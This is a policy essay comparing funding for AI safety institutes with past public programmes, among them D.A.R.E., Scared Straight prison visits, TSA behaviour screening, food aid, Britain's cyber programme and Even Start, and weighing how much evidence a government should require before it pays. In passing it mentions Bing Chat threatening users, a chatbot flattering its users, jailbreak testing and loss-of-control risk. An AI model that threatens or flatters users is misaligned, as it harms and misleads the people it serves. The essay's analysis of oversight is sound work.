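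Berman and Fox (2009), in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*, count more than 30 later evaluations of D.A.R.E. that found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* pooled 20 studies and found an effect on drug use below what researchers conventionally call small. The most damaging study, led by Dennis Rosenbaum, followed 1,798 pupils for six years and found that the benefits, such as knowing more about drugs and feeling able to refuse them, wore off within one or two years. Among suburban pupils, drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher with D.A.R.E. than without it. That is one subgroup in one study, so D.A.R.E. as a whole was probably ineffective rather than harmful.

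Police forces and school districts paid for most of D.A.R.E., so its total cost is uncertain. The economist Edward Shepard estimated in 2001 that the programme cost at least $1 billion a year, mainly in officers' time.

D.A.R.E. America, the charity behind the programme, fought the research. Rosenbaum says it used lawyers to sue or threaten critics. One D.A.R.E. director, quoted in Governing, said of the findings, "It's like kicking Santa Claus to me." The charity also argued that researchers had tested an outdated curriculum. Richard Clayton, who was evaluating D.A.R.E. in Kentucky, replied in Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo* that the new curriculum was only slightly different.

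A team led by Carol Weiss, a Harvard researcher, visited 16 school districts and found that almost everyone had heard about the evidence on D.A.R.E. Weiss had expected that schools kept the programme because they hadn't. Six districts had dropped it in the previous few years, and the research had played a part in each decision. Officials who kept it said that nobody should expect a few lessons to cut drug use, that the officers got on well with the children, or that their own local version was better than most.

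Berman and Fox find these reasons fairly sensible, though the Justice Department agency that paid for their report had also funded D.A.R.E.'s expansion. Rosenbaum objects that D.A.R.E. had promoted itself only as a way to prevent drug use. The objection is strong because a district that wants children to know the local police has no particular reason to do it through drug lessons.

D.A.R.E. did lose some of its reach because of the evidence. It was once in more than 90% of American schools, according to *Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization*. By 2009, D.A.R.E. itself claimed to be in about 75% of school districts.

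### Prison visits that increased crime

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten teenagers out of crime. Teenagers visited the prison, where inmates confronted them with stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. The film won an Oscar, and more than 30 places around the country copied the programme.

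The documentary had no comparison group. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials that did, with 946 young people in total. Seven of them reported the share who got into trouble again. One of these, a second Michigan trial, found very little difference, and the table shows the other six:

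| Trial | Young people | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36% to 39% | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% |

The trials measured reoffending differently, for example by arrests or contact with the police, but all of them found more of it among those who made the visit. Pooling all seven, Petrosino and colleagues estimated that a visit multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. If 30% of a group would have reoffended anyway, a visit would raise that to about 42%.

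The trials were small and old, and three of the eleven agencies in the New Jersey trial failed to assign teenagers at random. Excluding that trial lowers the estimate to 1.47, which still indicates harm.

The Illinois trial shows why people who ran these visits could honestly believe they worked. After the visit, 83% of the teenagers had no further contact with the police, and all the parents and teachers surveyed supported the programme. The only reason for doubt was that the figure was higher in the control group, at 88%.

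The researchers in Illinois advised against continuing or expanding the prison visits. In 2003, a year after Petrosino and colleagues first published their review, the state passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. A later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest-rated programme in its channel's history.

Funders had very little money to withdraw. A Maryland version of the programme cost less than $1 per participant, so budget offices had little reason to look at it. The main harm was the extra crime, which didn't appear in anyone's budget.

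### Watching airport passengers for signs of fear

From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, paid officers to look for travellers who showed stress, fear or deception. By 2012 it had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put the programme's total cost at about $900 million.

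The TSA had tried the method at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether it was practical to run. It then expanded the programme nationwide before anyone had tested whether the method could identify dangerous people.

A 2011 validation study found that the officers picked out more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did, but "high-risk" meant, for example, carrying a fraudulent document. The officers also knew which passengers came from the random group, so they may have checked them less carefully. GAO notes that the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, considered such limitations minimal.

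GAO looked instead at reviews covering more than 400 studies of how well people detect lies from behaviour. The reviews found that people do no better than chance, or only slightly better. This makes it unlikely that the programme worked, but most of the studies weren't about airports, so the programme is best described as having no usable evidence.

Counting successes would not have helped much, because attackers are so rare. About 650 million people a year passed through the checkpoints at these airports. If the officers wrongly stopped just 1 in 10,000 innocent passengers, they would stop 65,000 people a year, and there might be no terrorists to find. Nobody could tell from a year without an attack whether the officers were effective.

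In 2013 GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until the TSA had valid evidence. Homeland Security refused, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis. GAO then took the matter to Congress, which in March 2015 held back $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA later sent GAO 178 sources to support its revised list of 36 warning signs. GAO found that 175 contained no valid evidence for any specific sign, and the other three supported only eight of the 36.

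The TSA closed the programme in fiscal year 2017, seven years after GAO's first critical report, and moved about 2,660 staff and $196 million to ordinary passenger screening. The money was roughly a year's funding for the programme, and keeping it probably made the closure much easier for the agency.

### Feeding people with American crops on American ships

Food for Peace, the main US food aid programme, feeds hungry people, but its design is weak. Since 1954 Congress has required part of the food to travel on American ships, and most of it has come from American farms.

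In 1994 GAO found that using American ships to carry food aid added about $200 million a year in costs. One justification was that the ships and crews would be available in a war, but GAO's *Cargo Preference Requirements* (1994) reported that the Defense Department did not consider the ships carrying most of the food militarily useful. Congress lowered the required share from 75% to 50% in 2012. GAO's *International Food Assistance* (2015) found that the rule still raised shipping costs by 23%, or $107 million over three and a half years, and that its military value was uncertain. GAO asked Congress to clarify the rule so that agencies could save more, but as of February 2025 it had not found a bill to do so.

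The requirement to buy food in the United States is probably the more expensive rule. In 2009 GAO found that buying locally in sub-Saharan Africa cost about 34% less than buying and shipping American food, and took about 35 days instead of 147. In Latin America, however, there was no real saving.

President Obama proposed loosening these restrictions in his 2014 budget. The Center for Global Development calculated that, on an optimistic assumption, $330 million of emergency aid would reach 17 million people under his proposal, 8 million more than under the existing rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated that dropping the domestic rules would help an extra 4 to 10 million people a year, according to The Hagstrom Report's *GAO, AEI release cargo preference studies*. Congress mostly kept the rules. Devex's *What good is in-kind food aid?* describes constant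 pressure from the shipping industry to strengthen them.

The same interests then helped save the programme. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismantled Food for Peace along with the agency that ran it. KCUR's *Trump targeted an international food aid program* (2026) reported that legislators from farm states helped revive it that December under the Department of Agriculture, which now buys the food only from American farmers. The White House had proposed eliminating its budget, but Congress provided $1.2 billion for 2026, down from about $1.62 billion, according to CNN's *Los agricultores de EE.UU. están pagando el precio de los recortes* (2026).

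In August 2026 the Transportation Institute, which represents American shipping companies, celebrated a shipment of 28,420 tonnes of Louisiana rice to Kenya (*Restored Food for Peace Program Begins Kenya Shipment in New Orleans*, 2026). It said the voyages preserve the skills of American mariners. A cheaper programme that bought Kenyan maize would not have needed these voyages, so the shipping companies would have had less reason to support it.

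So the programme may need its expensive design to be funded at all. If local food always cost 34% less, $790 million spent locally would buy as much as $1.2 billion spent on American food. The domestic rules would then be worth keeping only if dropping them cut the programme's budget by more than a third. A cut that large is plausible after the events of 2025, but the calculation is biased towards the rules because it ignores people who die while the food is at sea.

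The coalition also can't guarantee that the food goes where people need it most. Dina Esposito, a former director of Food for Peace, told KCUR that only three of the seven countries chosen for 2026 were among the UN's ten worst hunger spots. Two others, Rwanda and El Salvador, needed little or no food aid but had agreed to detain migrants deported from the United States.

### Britain's £1.3 billion cyber programme

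The closest precedent for AISI is Britain's National Cyber Security Programme. It dealt with a fast-changing technical threat, did some of its work in secret and relied on private companies to protect themselves.

The UK's first National Cyber Security Programme ran from 2011 to 2016 and cost £860 million. The Cabinet Office managed it but did not evaluate it properly. The government nevertheless raised the budget to £1.3 billion for 2016 to 2021. The National Audit Office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) found that the Treasury had set this budget before the Cabinet Office had written its strategy. Individual projects had business cases, but the programme as a whole did not, so nobody could tell whether £1.3 billion was the right amount.

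The government said it increased funding because the first programme had brought substantial improvements, but not on the scale or at the speed the threat required. This may well have been true, but the same argument would justify an increase whatever the results were, since both success and slow progress count as reasons to spend more.

Measurement remained poor for years. By July 2018, officials were tracking only 17 of the strategy's 48 measures of success. The Cabinet Office then drew up a new list of 326 measures, but a third of them weren't in use. In early 2019, the Cabinet Office had high confidence that it would meet one of its 12 strategic aims, and low confidence in its evidence on six others. The National Audit Office couldn't publish progress on 11 of the 12 aims for security reasons. The government had also stopped publishing the annual updates it had promised.

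Parts of the programme worked, though. It set up the National Cyber Security Centre, which a parliamentary committee found impressive. The centre's Active Cyber Defence project blocked 54.5 million fake emails in 2017/18. That figure only measures output, but Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks also fell from 5.3% to 2.2% in two years. Some of the criminals may have moved their operations to other countries, so the fall may overstate the benefit to British victims. Still, this was the only area where the Cabinet Office had evidence of impact, so it gave the project more money.

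Weak evidence also cost the programme money. In the first two years, the Treasury took £169 million, 37% of the planned funding. It lent £100 million of this to counter-terrorism work and gave the rest to two government IT projects, one already in trouble. According to the National Audit Office, the money was harder to defend because the programme lacked a business case and evidence from the first programme.

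A parliamentary committee made much the same criticisms in June 2019, according to a summary published by Wired-Gov. Spending on cyber security still grew. The government's next strategy, which began in 2022, came with £2.6 billion over three years, although that sum also covered replacing old computer systems.

### Even Start, which Congress closed

Even Start combined early education, adult literacy classes and parenting lessons for poor American families. Congress launched it in 1989 with about $15 million and was spending $250 million a year on it by 2001.

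Even Start's third national evaluation, published in 2003, randomly assigned 463 families at 18 local projects either to the programme or to a control group. Children and parents improved about as much in the control group as in Even Start. Supporters reasonably objected that the 18 projects had volunteered and so might not have been typical, that many families attended only a fraction of the classes on offer, and that about a third of the control families had found similar help elsewhere.

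But the attendance problem was part of Even Start itself, and an earlier trial had also found little effect. The Bush administration rated the programme "ineffective", the lowest rating, and repeatedly asked Congress to close it. Congress cut its funding to $99 million in 2006 and $66 million in 2008, then ended the programme in 2011 after the Obama administration also proposed closing it.

Closing Even Start therefore took eight years after a clear result, even with presidents of both parties in favour. The programme had hundreds of local projects but no industry behind it. Other programmes already offered early education and adult literacy classes, so a legislator could vote to close it without seeming to abandon poor families. Congress was also looking for savings in the year it made the final cut. The evidence made Even Start an easy choice, but the programme might have survived in a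 year with less pressure to cut spending.

### How D.A.R.E. changed its lessons

D.A.R.E. kept its name and its police officers but replaced its curriculum twice. In 1998 a House appropriations subcommittee told it to revise its lessons, and federal officials brought its leaders together with their critics. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, then committed $14 million to a new curriculum for older pupils and a large trial in six cities. The foundation had noticed that D.A.R.E. was very good at training officers and getting into schools, regardless of what it taught.

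Early results in 2002 showed small improvements in pupils' attitudes to drugs and their ability to refuse them, but the final results, published in 2009, showed that pupils who took the new course went on to drink and smoke slightly more than the control group. *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings* reports that pupils in the same trial rated police instructors more highly than other instructors. The officials who told Weiss that children liked the officers were probably right, but their popularity made no difference to drug use.

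D.A.R.E. next adopted "keepin' it REAL", a curriculum with good results in earlier trials. This was an improvement, but *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers' Delivery of "keepin' it REAL"* explains that in those trials ordinary teachers had taught the lessons to older pupils. A version adapted for ten-year-olds did not prevent drug use, and critics argued that nobody had shown that police officers could teach the curriculum properly.

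*D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) tested a version for younger children. The pandemic disrupted the study, and only 1,486 of the original 6,122 pupils provided usable answers a year later. With three-quarters of the pupils missing, the study can't show whether the lessons work. *Public Health Implications of Cannabis Legalization* cites an estimate that "keepin' it REAL" returns $72 for every dollar spent, but that figure holds only if the lessons still work with a different teacher and a younger class.

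AI developers make the same mistake if they rely on tests of an earlier version of a model.

### Where AI safety funding looks similar

Several of these programmes kept their funding because their work was visible, and AI testing also produces plenty of visible activity. Thousands of uniformed officers at airports looked like security, just as 62,000 vulnerabilities and more than 30 tested models look like safety. A minister can announce such numbers straight away, whereas evidence of fewer attacks would take years to collect and might not exist. But voters see police officers in schools and airports and never see anyone testing an AI model, so the numbers impress ministers and journalists more than the public.

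Catastrophic AI harms are rare, so it is hard to measure whether AISI prevents them, just as it is hard to measure whether the TSA prevents attacks. AI-assisted fraud and hacking are common enough to count, so weak evidence is harder to excuse in programmes that target them. Active Cyber Defence was easier to measure because the attacks it targeted were also common.

AISI's testers also get feedback that the TSA's officers rarely got. The officers almost never found out whether a nervous passenger had been dangerous, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes. An AISI tester who tries a jailbreak usually knows within minutes whether it worked, and can try it again after the developer's repair. Evidence is missing on what happens later, when a real attacker looks for another way past the safeguards.

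Secrecy is another close parallel. The British cyber programme could not publish progress on most of its aims, the TSA removed sensitive details from GAO's public report, and the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Some secrecy is reasonable in all three cases, but it also hides poor results. It can hurt good programmes too. If CAISI has prevented serious attacks, it can't cite that success when asking Congress for more money, much as the cyber programme struggled to protect its budget from the Treasury.

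The argument that a growing threat justifies more money also applies to AI safety. Britain gave AISI another £120 million without citing any evaluation, in a year when AI incidents had become more frequent and more alarming. More funding was a reasonable response to the danger, as it may have been for cyber attacks in 2015, but an increase in hacking is not evidence that an institute can reduce it.

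Defenders of AISI can also point to benefits other than safer models, such as better-informed ministers and influence abroad. Informing the government was part of AISI's job from the beginning, which distinguishes this defence from that of the D.A.R.E. officials, who switched from claiming that their programme reduced drug use to claiming that it made policing friendlier. Making the public more confident in AI is a weaker defence, because confidence could rise even if the models became more dangerous.

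### Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody depends on AI testing the way farmers and shipping companies depend on food aid. AISI's largest group of grants went to projects in eight countries, and recipients outside Britain have no British MP to ask for support. The AI companies get free testing from the institutes and say they value it, but they would hardly suffer if it stopped, and some might be relieved. An AI testing institute is therefore much easier to cut than Food for Peace, even if the institute works. This may be partly why CAISI stayed at $10 million a year while local projects did so well.

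The rest of Britain's AI package is more like food aid, because its money for British start-ups, a chip design academy and regional AI partnerships gives firms and mayors a reason to want it to continue. Tying AISI to that package could protect its budget, as American farmers protected food aid, but could also make the testing more expensive or less independent. For example, a rule that AISI must buy its testing tools from British companies would gain it some supporters but might leave it with worse tools.

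AI testing is also far cheaper, so governments will have wasted much less money if the institutes turn out to be useless. The airport programme cost $200 million a year, 20 times as much as CAISI does. The British cyber programme averaged £260 million a year, more than four times AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

A cheap programme can still do harm, as the prison visits did at less than $1 a head. The main danger with AI testing is false reassurance. If a minister drops a planned law because an institute has tested a model, and the tests missed something important, the damage could be many times the institute's budget. Small programmes are also less likely to attract auditors. GAO returned to the airport programme several times, but nobody independent seems to have published an audit of AISI or CAISI.

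The biggest difference between D.A.R.E. and AI safety programmes is how fast AI changes. D.A.R.E. claimed that its critics had tested an old curriculum, which was a poor excuse because the lessons and the children taking them had barely changed. An AI institute could make the same claim with much more justification, since a safeguard that failed in 2024 may no longer exist. But good results go out of date just as quickly. An institute that dismisses old failures on these grounds can't keep citing old successes, because a safeguard that worked in 2024 may be useless against the models of 2026.

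Some findings last longer, however. If an evaluation showed that developers ignored half of AISI's reports, or had already found most of the flaws themselves, that result would still be relevant after a new model came out, because the companies, their incentives and AISI's lack of legal powers change much more slowly than the technology.

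## How much evidence should a government require before it pays?

A government should need less evidence to fund AI safety research than to restrict AI companies, because research can supply the missing evidence and a grant is fairly easy to stop. When delay would do a lot of harm, it is often best to start a programme and evaluate it as it runs. This works only if ministers would end the programme after a bad result, and the history of airport screening suggests that they may not.

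### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The argument grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

That same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that "highly committal policy" needs strong evidence about the risks it addresses. They warned that major laws passed without such evidence could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed agreeing in advance on which policy should follow if a particular capability or harm appeared. This is a good idea because people who disagree about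 how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it arrives.

Transformer noted at the time that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks. The implication was that governments should not act on those risks until they knew more.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring too much evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. The worst harms may also have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

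Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They say that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had business ties that the statement did not disclose. The statement's website later acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

Their point about who holds the data is strong. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in court, where people challenging AI systems often lose before trial because they need evidence to get access to a company's records, and that evidence is in the records. The tobacco comparison is weaker. By 1965 there was already good evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes doesn't exist yet. The business ties are a reason to read the 2024 statement carefully, but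 they don't make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which require them to take steps such as registering a model or reporting an incident. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence.

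The two sides have since moved closer together. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count modelling, history and adversarial tests as evidence, along with observed harm. They point out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. They support whistleblower protections, outside testing and incident reports, all of which are on Casper's list. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says the aim is to avoid being "paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence, and accepts that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation.

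The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a burden process rules are. Casper and colleagues point out that the major developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That answers the concern for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but less well for a smaller company that would have to meet a dozen new duties at once.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

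A government that waits for more evidence may not get it. Companies keep much of what they know about their training data and safety problems to themselves, and their internal models can be more capable than anything outsiders can study. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university can't train its own to study.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that delay can cost orders of magnitude more than early action, because the costs can multiply while a regulator waits for full information. This is plausible for a dangerous model that anyone can download and nobody can recall, but much less plausible for a chatbot that flatters its users, because the company can retrain it.

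One way out of the dilemma is to treat weak evidence as a reason to look for more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends doing this through measures such as independent risk assessments and incident reports. It also accepts that resources are limited and not every imaginable risk deserves them, so someone still has to decide which dangers are plausible enough to study.

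### Why research should face a lower bar than regulation

A rule for AI companies can delay useful products, favour large firms that can afford the paperwork, and be hard to repeal. A research grant costs a known sum, and its main product may be the evidence that a regulator lacks. If a government requires proof that the research will reduce harm before paying for it, it may be asking for evidence that only the research can provide.

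Both sides of the dispute seem to accept the need for research on AI risks. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues asked for more investment in this research as models became more capable. The first of the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues set for governments is to create institutes that study risks and test models. In February 2025, it was the only one of the 15 that Britain or the United States had met.

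In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, signed a letter against SB 1047 that said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Two years later she said she would have supported $100 million for CAISI. These positions are consistent if restricting companies requires stronger evidence than testing their models does.

The lower bar shouldn't apply to everything a government calls AI safety. AISI's tests produce evidence, but a cyber shield mainly delivers a service, so ministers should want some sign that it works before they pay for it nationally. A research institute could also keep citing the lack of evidence to justify its funding, so it should name in advance a decision that its results might change, such as whether to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

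### When is it worth finding out first?

The value of information is how much better a government can expect a decision to turn out if it learns something before deciding. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and has a 30% chance of preventing £500 million of harm and a 70% chance of achieving nothing. Paying now is worth £50 million on average (0.3 × £500 million − £100 million).

Now suppose that a £10 million trial could show for certain whether the programme works. The government would go ahead only if it did, which has a 30% chance, and would then gain £400 million. If waiting costs nothing, this is worth £110 million on average (0.3 × £400 million − £10 million). The trial adds £60 million because it removes a 70% chance of wasting £100 million, which saves £70 million on average, and costs £10 million.

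But waiting usually reduces the benefit. If the benefit halves to £250 million, testing first is worth only £35 million (0.3 × £150 million − £10 million), and paying now is better. The two choices are worth the same when waiting cuts the benefit by 40%.

How long a trial can run before it is no better than paying now depends on how long the programme would stay useful. If the programme's benefits would come evenly over five years, until new technology made it obsolete, a one-year trial would lose 20% of them and still be better than paying now. A two-year trial would lose 40%, so it would be no better.

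*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near. This is hard to apply to AI, where both learning and change can be fast. A tester may learn within hours whether a jailbreak works, but the model may be out of date within months.

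A government could in theory slow AI down while learning about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that nobody can reverse. Society learns about it either by using it more, which may spread something dangerous, or by waiting, which postpones its benefits. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns. But a minister who only waits for a trial of a safety programme does not slow AI down, because companies keep releasing models in the meantime.

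### Starting and evaluating at once

The government can also start the programme and run the trial alongside it. Suppose it spends £25 million of the £100 million during the trial, and stops if the programme does not work. There is a 30% chance that the government continues without delay and gains £400 million, and a 70% chance that it loses the £25 million. After subtracting the trial's £10 million cost, the average gain is £92.5 million (0.3 × £400 million − 0.7 × £25 million − £10 million).

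That is less than the £110 million from testing first when delay doesn't reduce the benefit. But starting at once is better if delay would reduce the benefit by more than about 12%, and it is far better than paying £100 million without checking.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the same three choices for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot teaches the company things it wouldn't learn by waiting, and the company can still decide against adopting AI afterwards. But the paper warns, citing earlier research, that this freedom is valuable only if the company has a credible right to stop, limited losses and a real decision to make later.

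Public programmes often fail that test. Congress took eight years to close Even Start, the family literacy programme, after a trial had found no benefit. If ministers would never stop the programme in the example, the value falls to £40 million, £10 million less than if they paid without a trial. The trial is worth paying for only if ministers are at least 19% likely to act on a bad result. The threshold may be lower, because an evaluation can also help managers improve a programme that nobody is willing to close.

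### What if the 30% is wrong?

The 30% chance is invented, and a real minister would have little basis for choosing a number. The table shows how much the answer depends on that number.

| Chance that the programme works | Pay now | Test first, no cost of waiting | Test first, half the benefit lost | Start and evaluate at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£50m | £30m | £5m | £7.5m |
| 30% | £50m | £110m | £35m | £92.5m |
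| 60% | £200m | £230m | £80m | £220m |

Paying now makes sense only if the chance that the programme works is above 20%, whereas starting with a trial requires a chance of just over 8%. A minister who thinks the chance is 10% and one who thinks it is 60% could therefore both support starting with a trial.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same approach to AI safety research as a whole. He points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of this research reduces the danger, so he asks how productive it would have to be. In his scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity he assumes, this would take about 17 months with all of a company's computing power,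 and the company has at most 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

Gan uses as inputs the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed. Many experts would dispute that figure, but the method shows that it is worth paying to learn how productive safety research is. Gan finds that better evidence on this would also reduce what customers have to give up for safety.

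Even a small chance of a very large harm may justify heavy spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades. Most of the scenarios he models justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion, or 30,000 times CAISI's appropriation. Jones notes that the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3% from Covid-19.

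This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but the $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. Jones says that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. Without evidence about that, supporters could justify almost any programme by naming a big enough disaster that it might prevent. If the programme in the example might avert £50 billion of harm, a 1% chance of success would make paying now worth £400 million on average.

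### Unclear results and other uses of the money

Real trials seldom settle a question. The laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices make a virus, for example, could not rule out either a large benefit or a large hindrance. If the trial in the example gave the right answer 80% of the time, testing first would be worth £72 million instead of £110 million, assuming no loss from waiting. At 70%, it would be worth £53 million, only slightly more than paying now.

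A government can limit this problem by starting with a cheap test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends moving to more demanding methods when the first results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. It also says that how to weigh the information a test will provide against the burden it imposes is still unsolved. A £10 million trial would clearly be excessive for a £5 million grant scheme.

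The example also leaves out other uses for the money. Suppose every pound could produce £1.50 of benefit in another programme, such as ordinary cyber defence. Paying £100 million now for an average benefit of £150 million would then be no better than funding that programme. Testing first would still be worth £15 million even if waiting halved the benefit, because the government would spend only £40 million on average. Starting the programme and evaluating it at the same time would be worth about £64 million. A tight budget is therefore a reason to test more, provided that the money saved goes to something useful.

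### Safety spending that does harm

A safety programme can cause harm as well as waste money. Suppose it has a 30% chance of averting £500 million of harm and a 10% chance of causing £500 million of harm. Paying now is worth nothing on average. Testing first is still worth £110 million if waiting costs nothing, because the government would never go ahead with a harmful programme. The value of starting the programme and evaluating it as it runs falls to £80 million if a quarter of the harm happens before the programme stops.

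The main way a testing programme could do harm is probably by missing a problem and giving false assurance. People also take more risks when they feel protected. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman that linked compulsory safety features in cars, such as seat belts, to more aggressive driving. Peltzman concluded that the riskier driving had cancelled out virtually all the benefit. AI users might check a model's work less carefully if a government institute had tested it. The effect might be much smaller for AI, so this is a reason to measure the net effect rather than to give up on safety measures.

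Weak rules can have a similar effect. In the theoretical analysis in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a low safety standard can backfire if it applies only to the firms that adapt an AI model for a particular use, while suitable standards for both those firms and the model's developer improve safety and performance. If this holds in practice, a testing institute that influenced only the firms adapting the model might achieve less than it appears to.

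Safety research can also speed up AI development. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it more useful, and so easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that work labelled as safety research may not improve safety any faster than it improves AI in general. If scores on a safety test closely track a model's general ability, they will probably improve as companies build better models, with or without a grant. A funder could ask applicants to show that their method raises scores by more than this general progress would.

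Today's public grants are tiny compared with what AI companies spend, so the danger that they speed up AI is probably small. False assurance is a bigger worry because even a small testing budget can produce it.

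## Which funding rules make money respond to evidence?

A funding rule can commit a government to act on a result before anyone knows who will lose out. Such rules have a fairly good record of directing money to better projects, and they sometimes stop a grant before anyone has won it. They have rarely determined a whole programme's budget.

### Bigger grants for better evidence

Between 2010 and 2016 the US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) awarded 172 grants worth $1.4 billion in three tiers. The stronger an applicant's existing evidence, the larger the grant it could get. Every recipient also had to pay for an independent evaluation. Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024), in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, give the results of the 148 evaluations that finished in time:

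| Tier | What the grant paid for | Evaluations | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Trying a new idea in a few places | 99 | 15% |
| Validation | Expanding an idea with some evidence behind it | 40 | 48% |
| Scale-up | Taking a proven idea nationwide | 9 | 56% |

Only 26% of all the evaluations found a benefit, meaning at least one statistically significant improvement for pupils and no significant harm. The top two tiers had a third of the grants but 73% of the money, so most of the spending went to grants that were more likely to succeed.

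Weaker studies explain part of the gap between the tiers. Evaluations that fell below the department's standards could not count as successes, and nearly all of them were in the lowest tier. Leaving them out raises that tier's success rate to about 23%, still half the rate of the others.

The fund made cheating fairly hard. All but one evaluator registered a plan in advance, which made it difficult to hide a bad result or search for a good one afterwards. The department also spent $25 million on expert advice for evaluators. But about two-thirds of the Scale-up recipients left a fairly large number of schools, teachers or pupils out of their evaluations, often without explaining why.

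A good result made a recipient eligible for a bigger grant but did not guarantee one. Of the recipients that found benefits in the lower two tiers, 38% later won a grant in the next tier.

The tiers did not protect the scheme itself from a proposed cut. The president's 2026 budget request included no money for the scheme's successor, according to a table in CEF's *FY 2026 House Labor-HHS-Education Committee Bill for Selected Department of Education* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that Congress moved to keep the successor's funding at $235 million.

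AISI could award its own research grants in tiers. A small first grant would pay a team to show that its method finds flaws somebody else has hidden in a small model. A second would pay an independent group to repeat the test on leading models, and a third would help developers adopt the method. The first two stages might take only months, because they don't have to last a school year, as education trials often do. Teams would be tempted to pick models that suit their method, so AISI should choose the models. It would also have to retest successful methods on each year's new models.

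### Three-quarters of the money for proven methods

The main US programme that sends nurses and social workers to visit families with young children has a simpler rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Maternal, Infant, and Early Childhood Home Visiting Program* (2023) explains that states can spend up to 25% of their grants on promising methods, which they have to evaluate rigorously. The rest must go to methods that the federal health department has judged effective. Twenty-three methods had qualified by 2023.

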